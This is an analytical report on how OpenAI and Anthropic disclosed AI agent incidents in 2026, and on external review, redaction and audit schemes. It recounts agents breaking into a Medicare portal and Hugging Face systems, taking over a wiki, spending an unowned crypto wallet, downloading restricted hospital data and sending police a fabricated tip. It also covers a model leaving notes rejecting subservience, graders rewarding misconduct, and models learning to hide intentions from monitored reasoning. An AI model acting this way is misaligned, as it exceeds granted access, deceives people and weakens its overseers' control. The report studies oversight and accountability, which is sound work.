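In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that a swarm of its AI agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board, but only after Reuters reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI later denied that any of its lawyers had pressured the employees, but the employees' allegation was about executives.

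OpenAI had handled an earlier incident differently. In July, its models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI treated this as a conventional security incident and disclosed it the next day, according to SiliconANGLE. It classed the wiki takeover as misalignment, meaning that a model did something its developer had not intended, and considered it similar to examples it had already published. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said that neither it nor other AI researchers had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. That was true, but a website's owner would want to know that the site was full of someone else's agents, however the developer classified the incident.

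A company's report of its own failure can be judged by when the company knew, whom it told, through what channel and how completely. For OpenAI's handling of a break-in at an Australian government website, the assessment differs from one criterion to the next.

### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November 2026. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. At around 4 or 5am on June 19, Australian time (June 18 in the United States), it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data.

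Nobody at OpenAI noticed the Medicare break-in at the time. After the Hugging Face incident, the company began searching billions of old training and test runs for similar behaviour, and by August 12 its security team had documented the break-in. On September 10, at 2:42am, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public.

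The agency's staff found the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on September 24.

| Who did not yet know | Australian dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
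| OpenAI's security team | June 19 to August 12 | At most 54 |
| The Australian government | August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 |
| The prime minister's office | September 10 to 19 | 9 |
| The public | September 19 to 24 | 5 |

OpenAI therefore took 83 days to tell Australia. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) gives 84 because it counts from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email.

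The first 54 days reflect badly on OpenAI's monitoring but not on its honesty, since it could not report what it had not noticed. It then chose to wait another 29 days. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that "we wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to those affected, as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He added that the company had learned it was better to tell people early, even with partial information.

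Wanting more facts is a fair reason to wait a few days, because a mistaken warning wastes investigators' time, but it is a poor reason to wait a month. European data protection law has dealt with the same problem since 2018 by giving companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data and letting them send the remaining details later. The delay also left the portal exposed, because OpenAI's model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, and others could have found it too. A developer should tell the only people who can fix such a flaw, though it can justify keeping the flaw from the public until they do.

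Albanese also objected to the channel, calling the manner of the notification "unacceptable" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI was reporting a break-in by its own agent, whereas a public mailbox is suited to strangers reporting flaws they have spotted. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws the company finds in other people's software, already mentions national cybersecurity bodies as possible recipients. Calling Australia's cybersecurity body would probably have saved most of the nine days, although the government could also have passed the message on faster.

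The email was fairly complete. It disclosed that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created "a small test file on the server". It also offered a briefing and supporting evidence. OpenAI's public account was less complete. On September 24, Novaknown reported that OpenAI had described access to aggregate statistics and file names, and that its account did not corroborate Albanese's statement that the model had also written files. OpenAI had told his government about the test file two weeks earlier. Writing to a server is more serious than reading from it, so a reader comparing the two public accounts could have concluded that the prime minister was exaggerating.

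Kwon agreed with a suggestion that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email. Although it was late, OpenAI volunteered bad news that it could probably have kept to itself, which is real evidence of honesty. Both sides said there was no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on September 28. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the company has since promised to notify affected parties immediately, send them regular updates and review its agents' tests back to November 2025.

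### OpenAI's published incidents

The week after the email, OpenAI published rules for disclosing misalignment and six reports written under them (OpenAI, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In one of the six incidents, a model in training left notes on 27 occasions telling its future self to feel "no obligation to be subservient".

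The Medicare break-in was not among the six. That omission is easy to defend, because Services Australia had confirmed the flaw only a day earlier and the tabled messages show that officials were worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

By October 16 the list had grown to 19 incidents. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, a model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, although it had questioned several times in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. Another model, which graded its work automatically, marked some of the resulting answers correct, so training may have rewarded the behaviour. In another incident, on June 26, a model found a cryptocurrency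 wallet that nobody had given it and spent money from it after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered this in September.

Other developers can use these details to check whether their own graders reward the same behaviour. The details are also unflattering, and a company that only wanted to look transparent could have picked less embarrassing examples. But the scheme is voluntary, and OpenAI decides what to report. It has not named the government website in the hospital case. It has also notified more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and outsiders cannot match those notices to the 19 reports.

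OpenAI said it was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for more cases, using about 7,000 dedicated chips. Catching the behaviour as it happens would be cheaper, and the company says it now monitors all of its reinforcement learning and test traffic.

### Anthropic's missing filters

Since May 2025, Anthropic has released its more capable models with classifiers, separate programs that block requests for help with biological weapons. In its August 2026 risk report, the company disclosed that these classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and test its models, from May 2025 until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to the models without the classifiers and produced about 133 million exchanges.

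A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking, as well as the logging of suspicious requests. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, many of them poorly. Anthropic admitted that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during the period to look for misuse. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of them, and 378 came from exercises in which people tried to elicit dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, but staff read only 92 conversations and would not have seen a dangerous one that Sonnet 5 missed.

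The Next Web's account does not give the date Anthropic discovered the gap. The company presumably knew about the gap when it closed it in April, unless it did so by accident. If it did know by then, it took between 106 and 135 days to tell the public, far longer than the 29 days OpenAI took to tell Australia about its discovery. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because no outsider had a server to repair during its delay, and checking 133 million exchanges takes time.

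But people were relying on a risk report that Anthropic had published in February 2026, while the filters were still off, which rated the danger "very low". Anthropic now says that report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A reasonable reader would have assumed that the rating took account of everyone who could use the models, including 50,000 contractors. On the evidence available, the omission was an honest mistake. Once Anthropic understood the gap, however, it knew the rating rested on incomplete information, and it left the rating uncorrected until its next scheduled report. A short correction in May would not have helped attackers, since the gap was already closed.

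Anthropic's eventual correction was unusually thorough. The company raised February's risk rating from "very low" to "low" and wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. It did not have to disclose either point. But it completely redacted another incident. Anthropic had asked a Claude model with access to internal documents to review part of the draft. The model's review included the objection that Anthropic could have published a version without the sensitive details, and Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair. METR's separate reviews of the report provide a more independent check.

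At the Australian inquiry, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said that the company would have told the government about a breach "within a matter of days or sooner", and that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. Three days later, Anthropic disclosed that during a test a Claude model had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The police called the two months it took to detect and report this "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The delay doesn't prove Orr wrong, because it includes the time before anyone noticed the tip, but it does show that a promise to report failures quickly is of little use if they aren't also detected quickly.

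### What the law would have required

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The act counts four things as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
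- a catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The Medicare break-in almost certainly falls outside the list, because it injured nobody and the agent attacked an Australian server rather than OpenAI's own controls. The missing filters also fall outside it, because they resulted from a wrong setting rather than a model's deception, and Anthropic found no resulting harm. If the Medicare case had qualified, OpenAI's 15-day deadline would have passed two weeks before it sent the email, and the act would have required it to report to California, not Australia.

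| Rule | Time allowed | Clock starts when the developer | Medicare break-in | Missing filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | discovers the incident | Almost certainly not covered | Not covered |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | determines that an incident occurred | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | learns that its model was involved | Arguable | Probably not covered |

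The entry for when New York's clock starts follows Governor Kathy Hochul's description when she signed the RAISE Act. The act takes effect only in January 2027, so it could not have applied to either case. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 was tougher. Its clock also started once a developer had facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. It covered models acting without a user's request and critical failures of technical controls, provided the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm. One could at least have argued that this wording covered both cases, but later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

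The EU's code lists cyberattacks among the serious breaches that signatories must report, so the Medicare case is arguably reportable under it. The German wiki incident is harder to classify because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out, it doesn't fit cleanly into either of the code's categories, security breaches and serious harm.

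The starting point of a reporting deadline can matter more than its length. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a process in which staff investigate an incident and then analyse whether the law requires a report. If the deadline runs from the company's own determination, the company can delay it by analysing slowly. Counting from discovery removes that advantage, but a company that rarely looks for problems will still have few deadlines to meet. Reporting deadlines therefore need to be paired with duties to monitor and to keep records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends specifying what developers should retain for investigators as well as what they should include in their reports. Anthropic's faulty setting shows why records matter, since it erased the usual trail of suspicious requests and left only the raw conversations. Orr likewise could not tell the inquiry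 whether customers had used Claude against Australian systems, because the company keeps no data for some customers.

### When candour is punished

A company that reports its failures supplies evidence that can be used against it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases found by searching public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. These numbers mostly reflect which companies published detailed examples, so they don't show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's, or that those of Google, Meta and xAI never do.

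Suppose that reporting a failure does a company 10 units of harm, through bad headlines and lost customers, and that being caught hiding it does 40. A company that cares only about this harm will stay silent if it thinks the chance of exposure is below 25%. For an incident like the Medicare break-in, which Australia might never have discovered, a company could easily decide that silence is the better choice. If regulators and customers treated prompt reports more leniently, reducing the harm from reporting to 4 units, the company would stay silent only if it thought the chance of exposure was below 10%.

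Mandatory reporting would reduce the penalty for candour by making companies that stay silent report too. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome it. They have some interest in saying so, because they have already faced the consequences of their own disclosures, but that doesn't make it a bad idea. Regulators could also require companies that found nothing to explain how they looked. "We found no incidents" means much more after a search of hundreds of millions of transcripts than after no search. If companies also reported how many runs they searched, readers could compare incident rates instead of raw counts.

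Aviation offers a model for treating self-reported mistakes leniently. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and shares the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension by the aviation regulator. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

A similar scheme for AI could let a negligent company escape punishment by filing a report. Lawmakers could limit this risk by protecting only prompt and complete reports, and by still allowing victims to claim compensation. They would also have to decide whether a break-in by an AI agent counts as an accident, a crime or an honest mistake, which Australia's government was still considering in October. OpenAI's email about Medicare would have come too late for protection under a ten-day limit.

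## Outside reviewers who see what the public cannot

A developer that cannot publish its evidence can still show it to somebody who knows how to judge it. This usually happens in four steps:

1. The developer gives an external reviewer non-public evidence, such as an unredacted risk report, test transcripts or interviews with staff.
2. The reviewer judges whether the evidence supports what the developer tells the public.
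3. The developer reads the draft review and may redact passages that would reveal its secrets.
4. The reviewer publishes the rest and says whether the redactions mattered to its conclusions.

For example, a developer might claim that its new model is only slightly more capable than the last one, citing the computing power it used to train each but withholding the figures from the public because rivals would want them. A reviewer can check them and write, "We saw the figures, they support the claim, and we would be much less sure without them." Readers then know how much of the conclusion rests on evidence they can't see. If the reviewer left out the last clause, readers couldn't tell whether the developer had redacted a minor detail or the whole argument.

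Private review also makes disclosure less risky, so a company with decent results has less reason to stay silent. But a company will share its secrets only with a reviewer who can keep them. METR, the nonprofit that has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026). This protects the developer, but few of the researchers' colleagues can check their work.

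### Anthropic's rules for redaction and review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out detailed rules for this process in version 3.4, which took effect in July. Anthropic may redact the public version of a risk report on four grounds:

- to meet legal obligations, including contracts with other organisations
- to protect intellectual property, such as training methods
- to protect public safety
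- to protect people's privacy

Anthropic adds that its reasons "include but are not limited to" these, so it can redact for other reasons too. California's SB 53 is stricter because it permits redactions only for the reasons it lists. Anthropic also promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to justify it briefly, though it warns that many justifications will be "very high-level".

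Under the policy, Anthropic must get an external review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. A report is significantly redacted if the redactions remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important for judging the overall risk, so that someone who had read only the public version could not meaningfully say whether she agreed with it.

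This definition is sensible because it depends on what the reader can still judge, not on how many words are missing. Removing a single number could make a report significantly redacted, even though removing ten pages about door locks might not. The chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. At least 200 employees receive the full text and can object if they think the public version hides too much. The Trust can also request a review that the rule does not require.

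The other condition is a weakness because Anthropic must get an outside review only after it decides that a model has crossed the threshold, and that decision is one of the judgements that most needs an outside check. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI was not yet doubling the pace of its research, so the rule did not apply to that report. METR reviewed it anyway and thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Anthropic deserves credit for inviting reviewers before it had to, but under the same rule, a company that wanted to avoid review could keep concluding that its models were just short of the threshold.

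When a review is mandatory, Anthropic may withhold from the reviewer only what the law forbids it to share or what it must keep back to preserve its legal rights. It has to send the reviewer the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and ask for public comments within 30 days. However, it may give different sections to different reviewers, so perhaps no single outsider will read the whole report.

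Anthropic promises to choose reviewers who understand how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, and who have reasons to be candid. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company. Nobody who works on the review, or manages those who do, may be related to, dating or living with anyone at Anthropic. The Trust must approve the choice.

The reviewer must also describe in general terms what the redactions cover, and say whether the stated reasons for them are convincing and whether they fairly balance Anthropic's interests against the public's. If any redacted passage is material to a disagreement with the company, the reviewer must say so. This last duty is probably the most valuable, because it makes it hard for a company to remove the evidence behind a criticism without readers finding out.

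### The pilot review of 2025

Anthropic and METR first tried the process in 2025. Anthropic had written a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that in August Anthropic gave METR the full report, the redacted version it planned to publish, and a critique by one of Anthropic's own teams.

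METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly weaken the abilities METR was testing. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR managed to hold only one of these interviews before it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

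The checklist still caught a probable error. If training penalises written reasoning that looks bad, a model may learn to keep its intentions out of the text, which would falsely reassure its readers. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but a reader of the public report could not have asked for those details.

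METR agreed that the risk was low. The redactions covered how Anthropic filtered its training data, how it trained its models and how the models differed. METR found them fairly small, clearly marked and justified. METR's main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory pursue bad goals almost by instinct, without writing anything revealing in its reasoning. METR thought this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

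An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems. The final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. One benefit of review is better reports, but someone who reads only the final version will think the company's original argument was stronger than it was. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power went into each model, so it was checking the company's reasoning more than its numbers.

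### Reviews in 2026

METR changed its practice the following year so that readers could see what a company had fixed. In March 2026 it published separate reviews of two versions of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3, and described the differences (both are linked in METR, 2026). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic generally represented its evidence clearly but could have improved the report with more analysis.

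In May METR published two versions of its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report. It recommended the original version, which judged the section as Anthropic first wrote it. Anthropic had also given METR a non-public supplement. This included an internal review and some results from the company's monitoring for signs of faster research, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

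In that review, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had been forced to rely on the evidence in the report. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in an important field. A reviewer can therefore endorse a company's conclusion while rejecting its argument, and only the rejection gives readers much information about how well the company assesses its own risks.

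The October review was harsher. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. The three METR researchers worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

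Examples that Anthropic had redacted from the public version also led the researchers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So the redactions, whatever their purpose, had made the company look better, and readers know this only because the researchers mentioned it in their review.

Anthropic had the right to veto that review or to redact any part of it, and did neither. METR made minor changes after the company commented on a draft, but did not change its conclusions. Anthropic's restraint counts in its favour, but a veto is still a bad rule because it makes the published reviews unrepresentative. If a company commissioned ten reviews, five favourable and five critical, and vetoed four of the critical ones, readers would see five favourable reviews out of six. Readers may notice a redaction, but not a review that was never published. Reviewers could reduce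 this problem by announcing each review when they start it.

Companies can also learn from preparing for a review. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

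### An assessment with most of its evidence redacted

METR had much better access for its study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

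The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depended heavily on the method, and other choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier figures had been too low or because Anthropic's models were less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

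A reader with only the published figures could reasonably believe that research had barely accelerated or that it had almost tripled in speed. METR's confidence in "about twice" came partly from evidence it could not show. In its redaction summary, METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

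Anthropic's reason for redacting is a good one here. Competitors could use a chart of which research tasks AI speeds up the most to decide where to invest. Helping them go faster would also make little sense after finding that AI research may already be moving too fast. But the company also had a commercial reason. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that month. Outsiders cannot tell which passages it redacted to avoid helping rivals and which it would have preferred to hide anyway.

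Anthropic left in the study's most alarming conclusion, that its models were improving twice as fast. This is some evidence that it wasn't mainly trying to avoid alarm, since a company with that aim would have redacted that conclusion first. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them "if this is what it takes to get the report". He also noted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might keep research from speeding up further. This is a real loss, because legislators who want to know how much time they have need that analysis more than the current speed. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

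METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to put it together. Another reviewer might have read the same evidence differently. Readers who can't see it are therefore relying on METR's judgement as well as its honesty, whereas one trustworthy witness would be enough to establish a clear-cut fact, such as whether a test took place.

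### Reviewers inside the company

METR compared several developers in a report published in May 2026. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence on whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies. xAI was not among them. METR wrote a private report for each company and could then publish only the non-public evidence that the company approved, whereas a right of redaction would have let it publish any evidence the company did not object to.

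In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's team had started. The team's six members have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto the team's conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

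Reviewers who work on site can find things that nobody thought to send them. In the 2025 pilot, METR depended on the documents and answers that Anthropic chose or agreed to give it. An embedded reviewer can look up how a test was run or ask the engineer who ran it, but she still has to know what to look for. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

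In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. With four organisations, one may notice what the others miss. However, each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI, so a problem could fall outside all four scopes. A seemingly harmless delay might also hold back a warning until after the launch it was about.

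| Arrangement | What the reviewer sees | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pilot, October 2025 | Full report, further documents, answers from staff | Checked the review for secrets, changed nothing |
| Four-company report, May 2026 | Internal models, their reasoning, non-public evidence | Approved the non-public evidence METR could publish |
| Anthropic misalignment review, October 2026 | Internal risk report only | Could veto or redact, did neither |
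| Anthropic acceleration study, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redacted most of the key evidence |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Material within an agreed scope | Can redact secrets and request delays |

### Whether to trust the reviewer

Private review requires readers to trust the reviewer instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if the reviewer is more independent and can do the job. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent enough, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

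On METR's independence, Gyges quotes its disclosure that some staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside. METR says it is funded by donations, tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses those that remain. Its record is a better defence, because in 2026 it twice told Anthropic that a section of a risk report did not support its conclusion, a criticism that friends of the company could easily have softened.

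The objection about authority is harder to answer. The law prevents a bank from removing its supervisors, but Anthropic can end METR's access, and both sides know it. A reviewer who wants to be invited back might soften a sentence or put off a disagreement until the next review without writing anything false, and readers could not detect this. The threat is weaker for a reviewer as prominent as METR, whose expulsion would make headlines, than for a little-known one.

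METR's staffing was small for the task. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's work, on one question about one company. METR also reviews OpenAI, so if its methods miss a type of problem, both companies may benefit.

A second reviewer helps a great deal if they make different mistakes from the first. Suppose each reviewer approves 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and an outsider thinks a claim is 20% likely to be true. One approval should raise her estimate to about 70%. A second approval, from a reviewer whose errors are unrelated to the first's, should raise it to about 96%. But if both reviewers saw the same selection of evidence and used the same tests, the second would approve whatever the first did, and the outsider's estimate should stay at about 70%.

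Extra reviewers can even make matters worse if the company may choose which of them to publish. With *n* reviewers whose errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes a false claim is:

1 − 0.9ⁿ

If each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of missing a false claim, the chance that at least one misses it is 27% with three reviewers and 41% with five. If a company quietly engaged five reviewers and published only the most favorable result, that review would catch only 59% of its false claims. Readers therefore need to know about every reviewer a company has engaged, including those whose findings it did not like.

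Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom said the dispute was about how they had communicated with METR.

### Who pays and who chooses

Most auditors in other industries are paid by the companies they audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own emissions auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely than auditors hired the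 usual way to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Reviewing an AI developer is also harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, and no one can check a judgement about catastrophic risk by repeating it. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that auditors behave differently when the company they audit does not choose and pay them.

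METR relies on donations instead of fees, although free use of a company's models also has value. Donations are unlikely to pay for large audit teams at every frontier developer. Commercial firms could supply more people, but they have other business interests. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture, one of Anthropic's own evaluators, also sells services based on Claude under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a commercial interest in Claude being found safe to sell. Developers could instead pay into a common fund and let a regulator or another independent body choose the auditor, much as the researchers did in Gujarat.

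### Graded and compulsory audits

Readers of a review also need to know how thorough it was. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed four grades of audit. At the lowest grade, an auditor examines a system for a limited time. At the highest, auditors monitor the company continuously and use methods that should work even if it is trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the technology for the highest grades is not ready.

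Grades would make it harder for companies to advertise a quick review as a thorough one. METR's October review, based on a single internal report, and its eleven-week study in the autumn were both "external reviews", but they deserve very different levels of confidence. A grade describes the auditor's effort and access, but it can't guarantee that the auditor asked the right questions. Companies might also aim for the cheapest grade that satisfies their customers.

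An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any American state. This deals with part of Gyges's objection, because those developers will no longer be able to respond to an unwelcome finding by going without an audit. But a legal requirement can't fix the shortage of qualified auditors, and a yearly audit is slow for an industry whose companies release new models every few months, since an audit finished in January wouldn't cover a model trained in March.

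### Proofs that need no trusted reviewer

For some narrow claims, cryptography can replace the reviewer. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. The standard illustration involves a colour-blind man holding a red ball and a green ball, which look identical to him. His friend wants to prove that the colours differ without saying which ball is which. The man puts the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and she tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right *n* times in a row would be:

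(½)ⁿ

After 20 rounds that is less than one in a million. He becomes practically certain that the colours differ, but still does not know which ball is red.

A developer could use the same principle to prove a test result. It would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its model's weights, which commits it to those weights without revealing them. It would then run the model on an agreed set of questions and publish a proof that the model with that fingerprint produced answers scoring, say, 92%. Anyone could check the proof, which would rule out altered answers or a different model. Meta's leaderboard announcement would have been much harder to misread if the score had come with a fingerprint that users could compare with the model they downloaded.

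Such proofs take a lot of computation. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang produced a proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes per question, a test of 1,000 questions would take more than ten days, and frontier models are much larger. Newer methods may be faster, but for now a developer is more likely to prove a few important results than everything its model does.

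A proof also establishes only the exact statement it proves. It cannot show that the test was good, that the model had not seen the questions in training, or that the model performed as well as it could. The developer might have run 50 other tests and proved only the result it liked. Nobody can be sure that the company is serving customers the same model unless each answer comes with its own proof. No one can prove claims such as "our monitoring would notice a dangerous model" this way, because they are not calculations.

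Cryptography could still make a human reviewer's work easier to check. If Anthropic had published cryptographic fingerprints of the evidence it redacted in November, a congressional committee or a later reviewer could confirm, without relying on Anthropic's word, that it was reading the same files METR had read, though it would still have to decide what they meant.

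## Employees, confidentiality agreements and whistleblowing

An outside reviewer can ask for a document only if she has some idea that it exists. Employees also know about things nobody wrote down, such as a warning that a manager dismissed in a meeting. In October 2026, 20 Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI about such a case. Citing *The New York Times*, they said that months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and that the executives had answered that testing needed to be quick to keep the releases on schedule.

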